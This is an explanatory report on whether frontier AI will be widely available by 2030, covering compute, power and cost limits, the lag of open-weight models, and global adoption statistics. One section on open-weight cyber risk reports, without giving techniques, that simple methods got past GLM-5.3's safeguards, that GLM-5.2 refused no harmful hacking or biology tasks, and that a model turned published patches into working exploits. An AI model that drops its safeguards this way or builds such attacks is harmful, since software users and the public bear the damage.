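Even at the lowest figure, everyone could have about 20 minutes of work a day from an agent as capable as the best models of 2026. Agents work quickly, so that is enough for many questions and small jobs, but not for everyone to run a large project. At the top of the range, each person could run nearly two agents day and night.

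But an equal division is unlikely. Companies can pay more than individuals, and a single firm may want thousands of agents. Location also matters. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the computing capacity since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. People elsewhere can use these machines over the internet, but only on terms that the owners and their governments accept.

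The table uses the amount of computing that an agent of today's quality needs now, which probably overstates what it will need in 2030. If algorithmic progress continues to make models about three times cheaper to run each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the same chips could run 27 times as many agents of that quality after three years. The best models of 2030 may need more computing than today's, though, so 2026-level agents could be plentiful while the newest ones remain scarce.

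Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing, investment and energy supply can all feasibly keep growing on trend until 2030. The most credible reasons it gives for a slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy. Growth could also speed up if AI takes over much of the research. The 2026 figures for memory, power and money suggest that keeping to the trend would be very demanding.

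### Limits on memory, power and money

Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, according to Epoch AI. They also used over 90% of the capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit. They can't get much more of either by outbidding other industries, which use so little. Further growth depends on manufacturers building new production lines, which takes years.

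Memory has also become a larger share of the cost of making AI chips. Epoch AI calculated that, for the chips those four companies design, memory rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Yearly spending on all components rose from about $22 billion to $52 billion, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI reported that memory prices spiked in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply.

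The limit set by electricity is harder to judge. OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which compares 1.9 gigawatts to the use of about 1.5 million American homes. If the fleet's power use kept tripling every year until the end of 2030, it would reach about 460 gigawatts, enough for more than twice as many homes as the United States has. Its power use will therefore almost certainly grow more slowly.

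More efficient chips slow the growth in electricity use. Over those two years OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold and its electricity use about tenfold, so computing per watt rose by about a third each year. If that continues, increasing computing 2.6-fold a year would still require the power supply to double each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, which implies that all AI chips drew at least 6 gigawatts. Five doublings would bring that to about 200 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

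In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency projected that data centres of every kind would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly double their use in 2024. That is an average of 108 gigawatts, about half of what the AI chips alone would need on the 2.6-fold path. The projection may be too low, because the agency made it before much of the 2026 building boom. If it is close to right, the lower row of the table is too high unless chip efficiency improves much faster.

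Each new data centre needs electricity, either delivered through power lines and a grid connection or produced by its own generators, and it also needs permission to build. Linford (2026) reported in *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* that, on the eve of the November 2026 elections, nine candidates for governor in American states wanted to pause new data centres. Linford also cited an estimate by SemiAnalysis that 70% of the capacity planned for 2028 in the United States is in 13 states, ten of which were electing governors. A few state governments could therefore delay a large part of the expansion.

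Paying for the build-out may be harder still. Spending on AI data centres and equipment was approaching $1 trillion a year in the spring of 2026, and Epoch AI judged that speeding up the build-out would require "dramatic economic changes". Even at the present pace, with computing growing 2.6 times a year, spending would have to grow about 1.8 times a year, because the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by about 30% a year. Four years of that growth would take yearly spending from $1 trillion to about $11 trillion, close to a tenth of what the world now produces in a year.

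So far companies have found the money. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. The industry needs enough customers to justify such spending. Li and Bye calculated that revenue of the leading developers would reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold. If 20% of the chips in their estimate produced frontier-model output that was sold at current prices, revenue would be between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion, so companies may be building for even faster growth.

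Duane McMullen, a reader of Li and Bye's article, objected that it is a big assumption to use current prices when prices fall by about half every quarter. At that rate, today's models would sell for about a thirtieth of their current price by the end of 2027, and the same volume of work would bring in less than $200 billion. Developers can avoid this only by selling newer models at higher prices or by selling far more work. Falling prices therefore make AI more affordable but also make it harder to pay for the chips. Li and Bye accept that the result could be a glut of agents. A glut would be good for users at first, but companies would then order fewer chips and the growth rates in the table would not last.

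### Could AI cost little more than its electricity?

Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall eventually to near the cost of electricity. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. It also reports that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost a similar amount, $35 billion.

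If the equipment lasts five years, the one-gigawatt centre costs $7.6 billion a year in construction and chips plus $0.9 billion in running costs. Electricity is only part of the running costs, so even if it were free, the cost of AI would fall by at most 11%. Including interest and profit in the total would make electricity's share smaller still.

Better chips bring the equipment and electricity costs of an answer closer together only if they make each gigawatt of equipment cheaper. A chip that does twice the work for the same price and power halves both costs. Computing per dollar grows by about 43% a year, and computing per watt has grown by about a third a year in OpenAI's fleet. These rough figures imply that the equipment for a gigawatt gets only about 8% cheaper each year. At that rate, its yearly cost would take around 25 years to fall to the level of today's running costs.

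This could happen sooner if memory makers catch up with demand, competitors force chip designers to accept lower margins, or data centres keep their chips for longer. Altman expects that machines will eventually build the chip plants and data centres, which would remove much of the labour cost. The gap between equipment and electricity costs could also narrow if demand from data centres makes electricity more expensive.

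Everyday AI can be very cheap without reaching Altman's floor, the cost of electricity alone. On Epoch AI's figures, a data centre running at full power all year costs about 97 cents per kilowatt-hour, including the equipment. At 0.34 watt-hours per query, a dollar would pay for about 3,000 queries, compared with 20,000 if electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour were the only cost. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would take five months to use up that dollar.

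## Release records: how soon the best models reach everyone

Low prices and enough chips help people only if developers let them use the models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) presents the optimistic view that any frontier capability will probably be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year.

The argument relies on competition, because a company that withholds its best model loses customers to rivals with similar ones. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models within three points of each other on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Other companies can follow because the training computation needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year, Epoch AI estimates. If the first model at some level took $600 million of computing to train, a follower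 could match it a year later for about $100 million, even without cheaper chips. Some followers then publish their models' weights (parameters), which nobody can withdraw afterward.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. The lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. For other leading models, the lag ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

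After an open-weight model is released, its lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, and 177 days for Ergo, the best American one.

Other general estimates are similar. On its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months in October 2025, according to the list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person, and put the lag at 4.4 months. The length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months, so the lag corresponds to a ratio of:

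2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Closed models could therefore do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could.

These figures may be too favourable to open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can tune a model to public questions or train on them by accident. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. When its researchers gave six models 11 tasks from their own work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. Six to ten months is probably a better estimate of the lag than three for someone who wants a model to carry out a project.

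### The lag in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a useful test of the argument because developers have strong reasons to restrict AI capabilities in this area. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index made up of cybersecurity tests. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162), a lag of six to seven months. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

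The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares release dates instead. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the earlier GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested it on a simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. There it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this second comparison as weaker evidence, because it had few such networks and could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. If the model struggled with long plans, the longer lag would apply to other long projects too.

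The lag has roughly held since then. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dates from June 2026 and Kimi's weights from November, about five months later.

### What it takes to run a model yourself

In August 2025 Epoch AI looked at the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost just under $2,500. It compared them with the best models of any size on two exams, a general index, and a ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. The models on the card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that benchmarks may overstate how good small models are, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

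The main limit is the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. A common form of compression stores each parameter in half a byte, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 13.5 gigabytes, which leaves room for the text it is working on. However, Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* reported severe software bottlenecks on speed that memory capacity alone could not overcome. The largest open-weight models don't fit on one card. Kimi K2.6, at 500 gigabytes, would need at least 16, which would cost about $40,000 at the 2025 price, excluding the rest of the equipment.

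Home users therefore have to wait for a smaller model that is equally good. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, describes a 2026 talk in which Ahmad Osman predicted, conservatively in his view, that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. Closed models had reached that level several months before GLM-5.2 came out, so home users would get it nearly two years after the first closed models did. This is one speaker's forecast, whereas Epoch AI measured its shorter lag, though more on exams and short answers than on long work.

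Far fewer people can afford a $2,500 graphics card than the billions who, according to Epoch AI, have access to models that run on a personal computer. Most people will use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, or will use much smaller ones. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. Such a model does one job well, but it is far less capable than an agent that can carry out any idea.

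### Models that developers hold back

All these lags are measured from the day a closed model goes on sale. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The delay between the first model to reach a given level and public access to that level would then be longer than the measured lag, by an amount outsiders can't see. For example, Epoch AI's data from May 2026 list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased.

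Developers also release some models in stages. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and opened it to everyone else 13 days later. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself.

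This restriction gave defenders a head start of about five months, though some observers thought it was pointless. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. That same month, Uren (2026) prematurely argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar capabilities had arrived, in the form of GLM-5.3.

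This is good evidence that holding back one model delays access but does not prevent it, as long as someone else publishes a similar one. Whether others will keep doing so depends partly on money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It also suggests that closed laboratories could gain a lasting advantage by training models directly on their users' feedback, which a developer gets less of when people run its models elsewhere.

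The owner of a closed model can also refuse to serve a customer, an industry or a country, and can withdraw the model later. People without access have to use a competitor's model or one with open weights.

### What governments could change

In the summer of 2026, politicians in Washington debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla. Such a ban would have a limited effect on the lag, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Without any American ones, Raschka's figure for 3 December would still have been 93 days. If Chinese companies had published no weights, it would have been 177 days, assuming that Amazon could have built Ergo just as quickly without Chinese models to learn from. A decision by the Chinese government to keep weights private could therefore roughly double the lag.

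A mandatory six-month wait before each release of a closed model would make every new level of ability arrive six months later, which matters little for abilities that already exist in 2026. A requirement for government approval, with no deadline, could keep a model from the public indefinitely. Either rule would be weaker if it applied in only one country and foreign developers released similar models. Neither rule could recall weights that people have already downloaded.

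### Should everyone have the best models?

The argument for wide access is mainly about power. If a few companies control the best AI, they can decide who may use it, for what and at what price. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compares the situation to the early web, when one company tried to own "the front door". It also points to groups that no large developer would serve, such as a Māori broadcaster that builds its own speech models and keeps the recordings under its community's control. AISI adds that users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own tasks, and rely on it without worrying that a provider will change or retire it.

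Those same properties make misuse hard to stop. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban people and fix weak safeguards. With open weights, users can remove the safeguards, and AISI calls the resulting risk persistent and irreversible. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites tests by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks on hacking or on biology with potentially harmful uses. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Claude. They work for a competitor, but SaferAI also found weak safeguards in the earlier model. In a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

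The same skills help defenders find and fix faults, so the disagreement is partly about who benefits first. Lambert (2026) reconsidered the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* after a wave of serious software vulnerabilities that October. He took reports of overstretched response teams as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in discovered vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

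A temporary restriction, like the one on Mythos Preview, is a reasonable compromise where defenders can use the time to fix weaknesses. It works less well for dangers that can't be fixed quickly, which may include some in biology. It also gives the people chosen for early access an advantage over everyone else, which becomes more valuable as models improve.

### The AI of 2026 and the AI of 2030

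Anyone with suitable hardware will still be able to run Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2030, whatever companies and governments do next. By Raschka's measure, the model matches the general level that closed models reached in September 2026. If the lag for home computers stays at about two years, a good graphics card will run models of that level by late 2028. The evidence that much of 2026's AI capability will be widely available in 2030 is therefore strong, although people without such a card will still need a host they can afford and are allowed to use.

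The record does not, however, support the claim that everyone will have the best AI of 2030. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep becoming capable of new and more valuable tasks. With a lag of four to ten months, open-weight models at the end of 2030 would match closed models released between February and August of that year. How much that lag matters depends on how fast AI is improving by then. If the length of tasks that models can handle still doubles every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months means closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If it doubles every two months, the same lag means they can do tasks 4.6 times as long.

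## Usage logs, surveys and payment records: who uses AI now

Published estimates of how many people use AI differ by more than a billion because researchers count different groups of people, over periods from a week to half a year, and disagree about what counts as use. Someone who used ChatGPT only once, in April, is counted in one dataset but not in another that covers a single week in September.

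### Four counts of AI users

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or other material on request. They made up 18.8% of that age group worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to a report by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) on Microsoft's next release.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, gives a much higher adoption figure of 53% within three years of ChatGPT's launch. This figure comes from a survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, but readers can easily mistake it for a world figure because the next sentence in the report compares countries. The same paragraph of the report also gives Microsoft's estimate for the United States in late 2025, which is 28.3%, little more than half the survey figure.

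*Worldwide GenAI Adoption Forecast 2026*, by Elliott and Rawlings of the market research company eMarketer, forecast that 2.39 billion people would use generative AI each month in 2026. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in late September, by its own count, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| Source | Who could be counted | What counts as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People aged 15 to 64 worldwide | At least one visit to a tracked AI tool in the quarter | 18.8% |
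| Stanford HAI | Americans aged 18 to 64 | Respondents' own statement that they use generative AI | 53% |
| Elliott and Rawlings | Everyone in the world | Use in a month | 2.39 billion |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own users | Use in a week | 1.2 billion |

About 5.3 billion people are between 15 and 64, so Microsoft's figure of 18.8% means that about 1 billion of them used at least one of the tools it tracks over three months. OpenAI alone counted more users than that in a week. Some of OpenAI's users are outside the age range, and one person can have several accounts. But Microsoft's figure should also include everyone who uses only Gemini, DeepSeek or another rival, so Microsoft's figure is probably too low.

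American data are consistent with this. In the survey estimates that Stanford HAI cites, the share of adults using generative AI rose from 48% in 2025 to 56% in early 2026. Microsoft's estimate for the United States rose from 26.3% in the first half of 2025 to 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026. These are similar proportional increases, 17% and 19%, despite the large gap in levels, so Microsoft's series seems more reliable for trends than for levels.

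If Microsoft's estimates are lower than survey estimates by the same factor in every country, about a third of the world's working-age population, or 1.8 billion people, used AI in mid-2026. This figure is rough because the factor comes from one country, but it lies between OpenAI's count and eMarketer's forecast. The number of users in 2026 is probably between 1.2 and 2.4 billion, or about 15 to 30% of the world's population.

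OpenAI's count of ChatGPT users for September 2026 equals about 15% of the world's population, half the 30% that Altman had thought ChatGPT might reach by October.

### How Microsoft turns computer logs into a world estimate

No one surveys AI use in the same way in every country, so Microsoft starts from *telemetry*, the usage data that Windows computers send back to the company. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the method. They first calculate the share of Windows users who visit any of 19 AI tools, and multiply it by an estimate of how many working-age people have a computer or tablet. This gives a desktop share, D. To estimate the mobile share, M, they multiply D by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop internet traffic. The final figure is:

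AI user share = D + M − D × M

Suppose 40% of a country's Windows users visit an AI tool and half of its working-age people have a computer. D is then 20%. If people there use the internet equally on phones and computers, M is also 20%. Adding D and M and subtracting the last term, 4%, to avoid counting people twice gives 36%.

Subtracting 4% assumes that people who use AI on a computer are no more likely than others to use it on a phone, when they probably are more likely. If exactly the same people used both, the right answer would be 20%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption could inflate the result slightly, but this example shows that the error could be large.

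The method can also make the estimate too low. When a country's ratio of mobile to desktop traffic is more than 1.8 times its regional average, the researchers use the average instead. This guards against unreliable data, but it can miss people in countries where a phone is the only device most people own. The 2025 estimate for India was 14.2%, or roughly 140 million people, while Elliott and Rawlings expect 406.5 million monthly users there in 2026.

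The difference for China is similar. Misra and colleagues estimated just over 195 million users in 2025, and Elliott and Rawlings expect 545.6 million. A year's growth is unlikely to explain this nearly threefold difference. Microsoft has little data from parts of China, and its list of tools includes DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the country's most popular chatbots.

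Privacy settings also affect the results. Many Windows users, especially in parts of Europe, refuse to share their data. Where fewer people than average share it, the researchers mix the country's figure with the world average:

adjusted share = (a / A) × country's figure + (1 − a / A) × world average

Here *a* is the proportion of users who share data in that country, and *A* is the worldwide proportion. If *a* is half of *A*, the country's own figure and the world average get equal weight. A country where 45% of people use AI would then appear at 30% if the world average were 15%. Small differences in rank between European countries may therefore reflect rates of data sharing as much as AI use.

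A high share of AI users does not mean that people use AI often. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that one visit during the period is enough to count someone as a user. Microsoft excludes people with less than 90 minutes of activity a month, but those minutes include everything they do on the device, not just AI use. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) nevertheless described the data as showing how many people use AI daily.

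### Growth since early 2025

The table combines Microsoft's own reports with second-quarter figures from RYT9 and from a Chinese news report, ifeng's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The Global North here means wealthy industrial countries, including Japan and South Korea. The Global South means developing countries, including most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia.

| Period | World | Global North | Global South | United States | South Korea | United Arab Emirates |
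|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 26.3% | 25.9% | 59.4% |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 28.3% | 30.7% | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 31.3% | 37.1% | 70.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 33.0% | 40.6% | 73.3% |

The share of the world's working-age people counted as AI users rose by 1.5 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 and by 1 point in the second. At that pace, most working-age people would still not be counted as users in 2030. Singapore was second in the latest ranking at 64.3%, and Ireland, France and Norway were each just under 50%. The United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, was 21st.

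Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* describes a widening divide between North and South. The gap grew from 9.8 percentage points in early 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, but use grew at nearly the same rate in both, by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely to use AI at the start of that period and 1.78 times as likely at the end.

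The South nevertheless has more users. For the two regional shares to average 18.8%, about four-fifths of working-age people must live in the South, which gives it roughly two-thirds of the world's users. Its actual share of users may be higher, because Microsoft's method is weakest in countries where people mainly use phones.

### What holds poorer countries back

Using a chatbot normally takes electricity, an internet connection and some digital skills. Microsoft compared how many people have each of these with how many use AI. Its figures for electricity, internet and skills come from international organisations and mostly predate 2026.

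| Share of people with | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Any use of generative AI, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

By a rough calculation, raising internet access in the South to the northern level would close a little under half of the gap in AI use. About 23% of people with internet access in the South used AI (15.4 divided by 65.7). If that proportion held as access rose, 21.1% of people in the South would use AI instead of 15.4%. Matching the North's digital skills as well would close slightly more than half of the gap. The rest must have other causes, which could include income, language, trust or the kind of work people do.

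Misra and colleagues emphasize internet access more. They looked at the 15 countries with the lowest internet access among those with enough data for their own estimate. On average, 9% of working-age people in these countries used AI, compared with 17% across the full set of 111 countries. Among people with internet access, however, the average in the 15 countries was 23%, slightly above the 20% elsewhere. In Pakistan, 10% of all working-age people used AI, compared with 33% of those online. In Zambia, the shares were 12% and 34%.

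Their conclusion that access is the main barrier in these countries is plausible, but the people already online there are probably richer, better educated and more urban than those still offline. Misra and colleagues warn that people who get connected later may take up AI more slowly. Some other figures in their full table deserve no weight. The researchers had too little data for Burundi, so they took a regional average of about 6% and divided it by the country's very low rate of internet access. This produced an estimate that 55% of Burundi's internet users use AI, a higher share than the table gives for Norway.

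According to Misra and colleagues, about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, which would be around 2.7 billion people. In low-income countries, only 27% of people have it. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) reports that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in the AI economy. That is too many to include only people who are offline, so the figure presumably also covers many who have a connection but not the skills.

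Small models that run on a phone, like the cassava model described earlier, work without a connection, but their users still need a phone and a way to charge it.

Language is another barrier, but it is shrinking. Microsoft reports that an OpenAI model from 2023 answered 70% of questions correctly on a broad exam in English but 50% in Japanese. By August 2024 a newer model scored 89% in English and 80% in Japanese, and on a harder version of the exam GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Japan's share of AI users grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. South Korea's share grew even faster, which Microsoft links partly to GPT-5's better Korean.

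Better language skills are a likely cause, but around the same time South Korea's government promoted AI and ChatGPT gained popular features such as image generation. It is also unclear how many languages have improved, because the multilingual exam that Microsoft cites covers only 14, including Swahili and Yoruba but not most other African languages.

The spread of DeepSeek suggests that price and availability matter too. The Chinese company offers a free chatbot and publishes its models' weights. After it launched a new model in January 2025, China's share of AI users rose from 8% to 20% within months, while the American share stayed at around 25%, according to Misra and colleagues. Publicity and national pride may also have contributed to the rise in China. Microsoft found that DeepSeek was also popular in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus and was gaining users across Africa, helped by partnerships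 with firms such as Huawei. Microsoft's data are especially thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

Access explains less of the variation within rich countries. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* puts use at 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. The rural figure equals the average for the Global South, even though nearly all rural Americans have electricity and most speak English, the language AI companies have served best. Use is 28.6% in counties where many residents are aged 18 to 24 and 20.3% in other counties, and some college towns have rates similar to those of the leading countries. Age, education and type of work therefore seem to matter a great deal even where AI is easy to access.

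### How many organisations use AI

Companies appear to have adopted AI far more widely than individuals. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, summarised by Stanford HAI, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT, up from 78% a year earlier. These figures include older kinds of AI, such as software that forecasts sales. For generative AI alone, Stanford HAI's chapter gives 79% in its main text and 70% in its highlights.

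A company counts toward the 88% even if only one team uses AI. A bank with 20,000 employees would be included if it gave a chatbot to just 200 people in marketing. The figures for individual functions are much lower. The highest was 58%, for managing internal knowledge at business, legal and professional services firms and for software engineering at technology companies.

The survey is also a poor guide to the typical business. Most firms are small, and larger companies were the most likely to report that they had moved beyond pilot projects. If every firm counted equally, whatever its size, the figure would very probably be well below 88%. Stanford HAI itself advises readers to treat these self-reported results as an indication of direction.

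In nearly every function, fewer than 10% of respondents said their organisation used agents at scale, and even in IT at least about two-thirds reported no use. Technology companies were ahead, with 24% using agents at scale in software engineering.

These answers date from 2025, and agents have spread since then. Microsoft counted 83,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) linked to AI agents on the code-sharing site GitHub in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026. This is direct evidence of agents doing work, but only in programming. Microsoft also reported in October 2026 that the number of daily users of Copilot, its AI assistant, had grown more than fivefold (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows*, 2026). That growth is hard to interpret without the starting number, and Microsoft has an interest in making demand look strong.

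Payment records avoid some of the problems of surveys, because a company that pays for AI every month probably uses it. They also show how unequal that use is. The top 1% of firms on Ramp were spending enough per employee each month to buy 360 ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions. But payment records leave out free tools and employees' personal accounts, and Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms.

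### Heavy and light use

A person who asks one question a month and a programmer who runs several agents all day each count as one user. Microsoft wrote that "intensity of use" had increased in the leading economies, but its evidence was the number of economies where over 30% of people use AI. That number measures adoption, since it would be the same whether those people used AI once or every hour.

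Over 35 million people a week use ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for office work and programming, and 2.5 million businesses are OpenAI customers, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's announcement. The 35 million are about 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. This somewhat understates agent use, because some people also hand over long tasks in the ordinary version of ChatGPT, but most users evidently do not rely on the tools best suited to carrying out a project.

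This small group can still account for much of the work AI does. On the marketplace OpenRouter, agents used about five times as many tokens as people did. The number of users and the amount of computing can therefore grow at very different rates.

Anthropic's Economic Index gives more detail about what people do with Claude, sorting conversations by type of task and by how much the user delegates. Computer and mathematical tasks made up close to 40% of use throughout 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Education and library tasks grew from 9% to about 14%. Claude is particularly popular with programmers, so the mix probably differs on ChatGPT or Gemini.

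The Index calls a conversation *automation* when the user tells Claude to complete a task on its own, and *augmentation* when the two work on it together. The share of conversations classed as automation rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. Augmentation fell from 55% to 47%, then recovered to 52%. Stanford HAI concludes that people are delegating more, but the evidence for a trend is weak, because there are only four readings and the last is only four points above the first. A request for a finished email counts as automation, so the share does not measure how large the delegated tasks are.

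### Wide availability, uncertain results

Usage data show that AI can reach most of a population at 2026 prices. If Microsoft's estimates are roughly right, nearly three-quarters of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and almost two-thirds in Singapore used it during a three-month period. In the United States, 44% of adults surveyed in early 2026 did not use it. Most of the tools are already free or nearly free, so further price cuts alone are unlikely to persuade many of them to start.

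It is much harder to tell from these data whether AI helped anyone complete something. A log can record that a woman asked a chatbot how to open a bakery, but not whether she opened one. Surveys can cover results, and in McKinsey's, 64% of respondents at organisations that use AI said it had improved innovation. On many other measures, about as many respondents reported no effect as reported an improvement. These answers are opinions, often from people whose company chose to buy the technology, and the survey did not compare their companies with similar ones that did not use AI.

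Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured more directly how much individuals value AI, in a study that Stanford HAI reports. They ran online choice experiments with 1,400 Americans in 2025 and 2,000 in early 2026 to find out how much people would have to be paid to give up all generative AI tools for a month. The average among users rose from $98 to $125. With about 115 million American users, the 2026 average comes to $172 billion a year, far more than AI companies earn from generative AI in the United States.

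The median user would give up all generative AI tools for a month in exchange for $11.40, up from $3.40 a year earlier but still less than the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. The average was 11 times as high as the median because a minority of users value the tools very highly. How often someone used AI was the best predictor of the amount they asked for. People may underestimate how much they would miss the tools. But someone who relied on AI for an important project would presumably ask for much more than $11.40, so AI was probably still a convenience for most American users in early 2026.

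## Earlier technologies and the shape of diffusion

The usage figures for 2026 may come from early in AI's *diffusion*, its spread through a population or an economy. The diffusion of a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. Few people adopt it at first, then many do within a short time, and growth slows as fewer people are left to join. A forecaster can fit such a curve to the early figures for AI and extend it to 2030, but the result depends heavily on assumptions that the forecaster cannot test with those figures.

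### Hybrid corn

The standard economic study of this pattern is about maize. American seed companies began selling hybrid corn on a large scale in the early 1930s. It comes from crossing genetically different plants and yields more than older varieties, yet farmers in some states switched years before farmers in others. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the data for each state and farming district:

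share at time t = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, the share that the technology finally reaches. The speed is b. The date m, when the curve reaches half of K, fixes its position in time, though Griliches marked the start by the date when hybrids reached 10% of an area's corn acreage. The same curve can be written as a growth rate:

growth per year = b × share × (1 − share / K)

Growth is slow at first because the share is small, fastest when the share is halfway to its ceiling, and slow again near the end because the share has little room left to grow.

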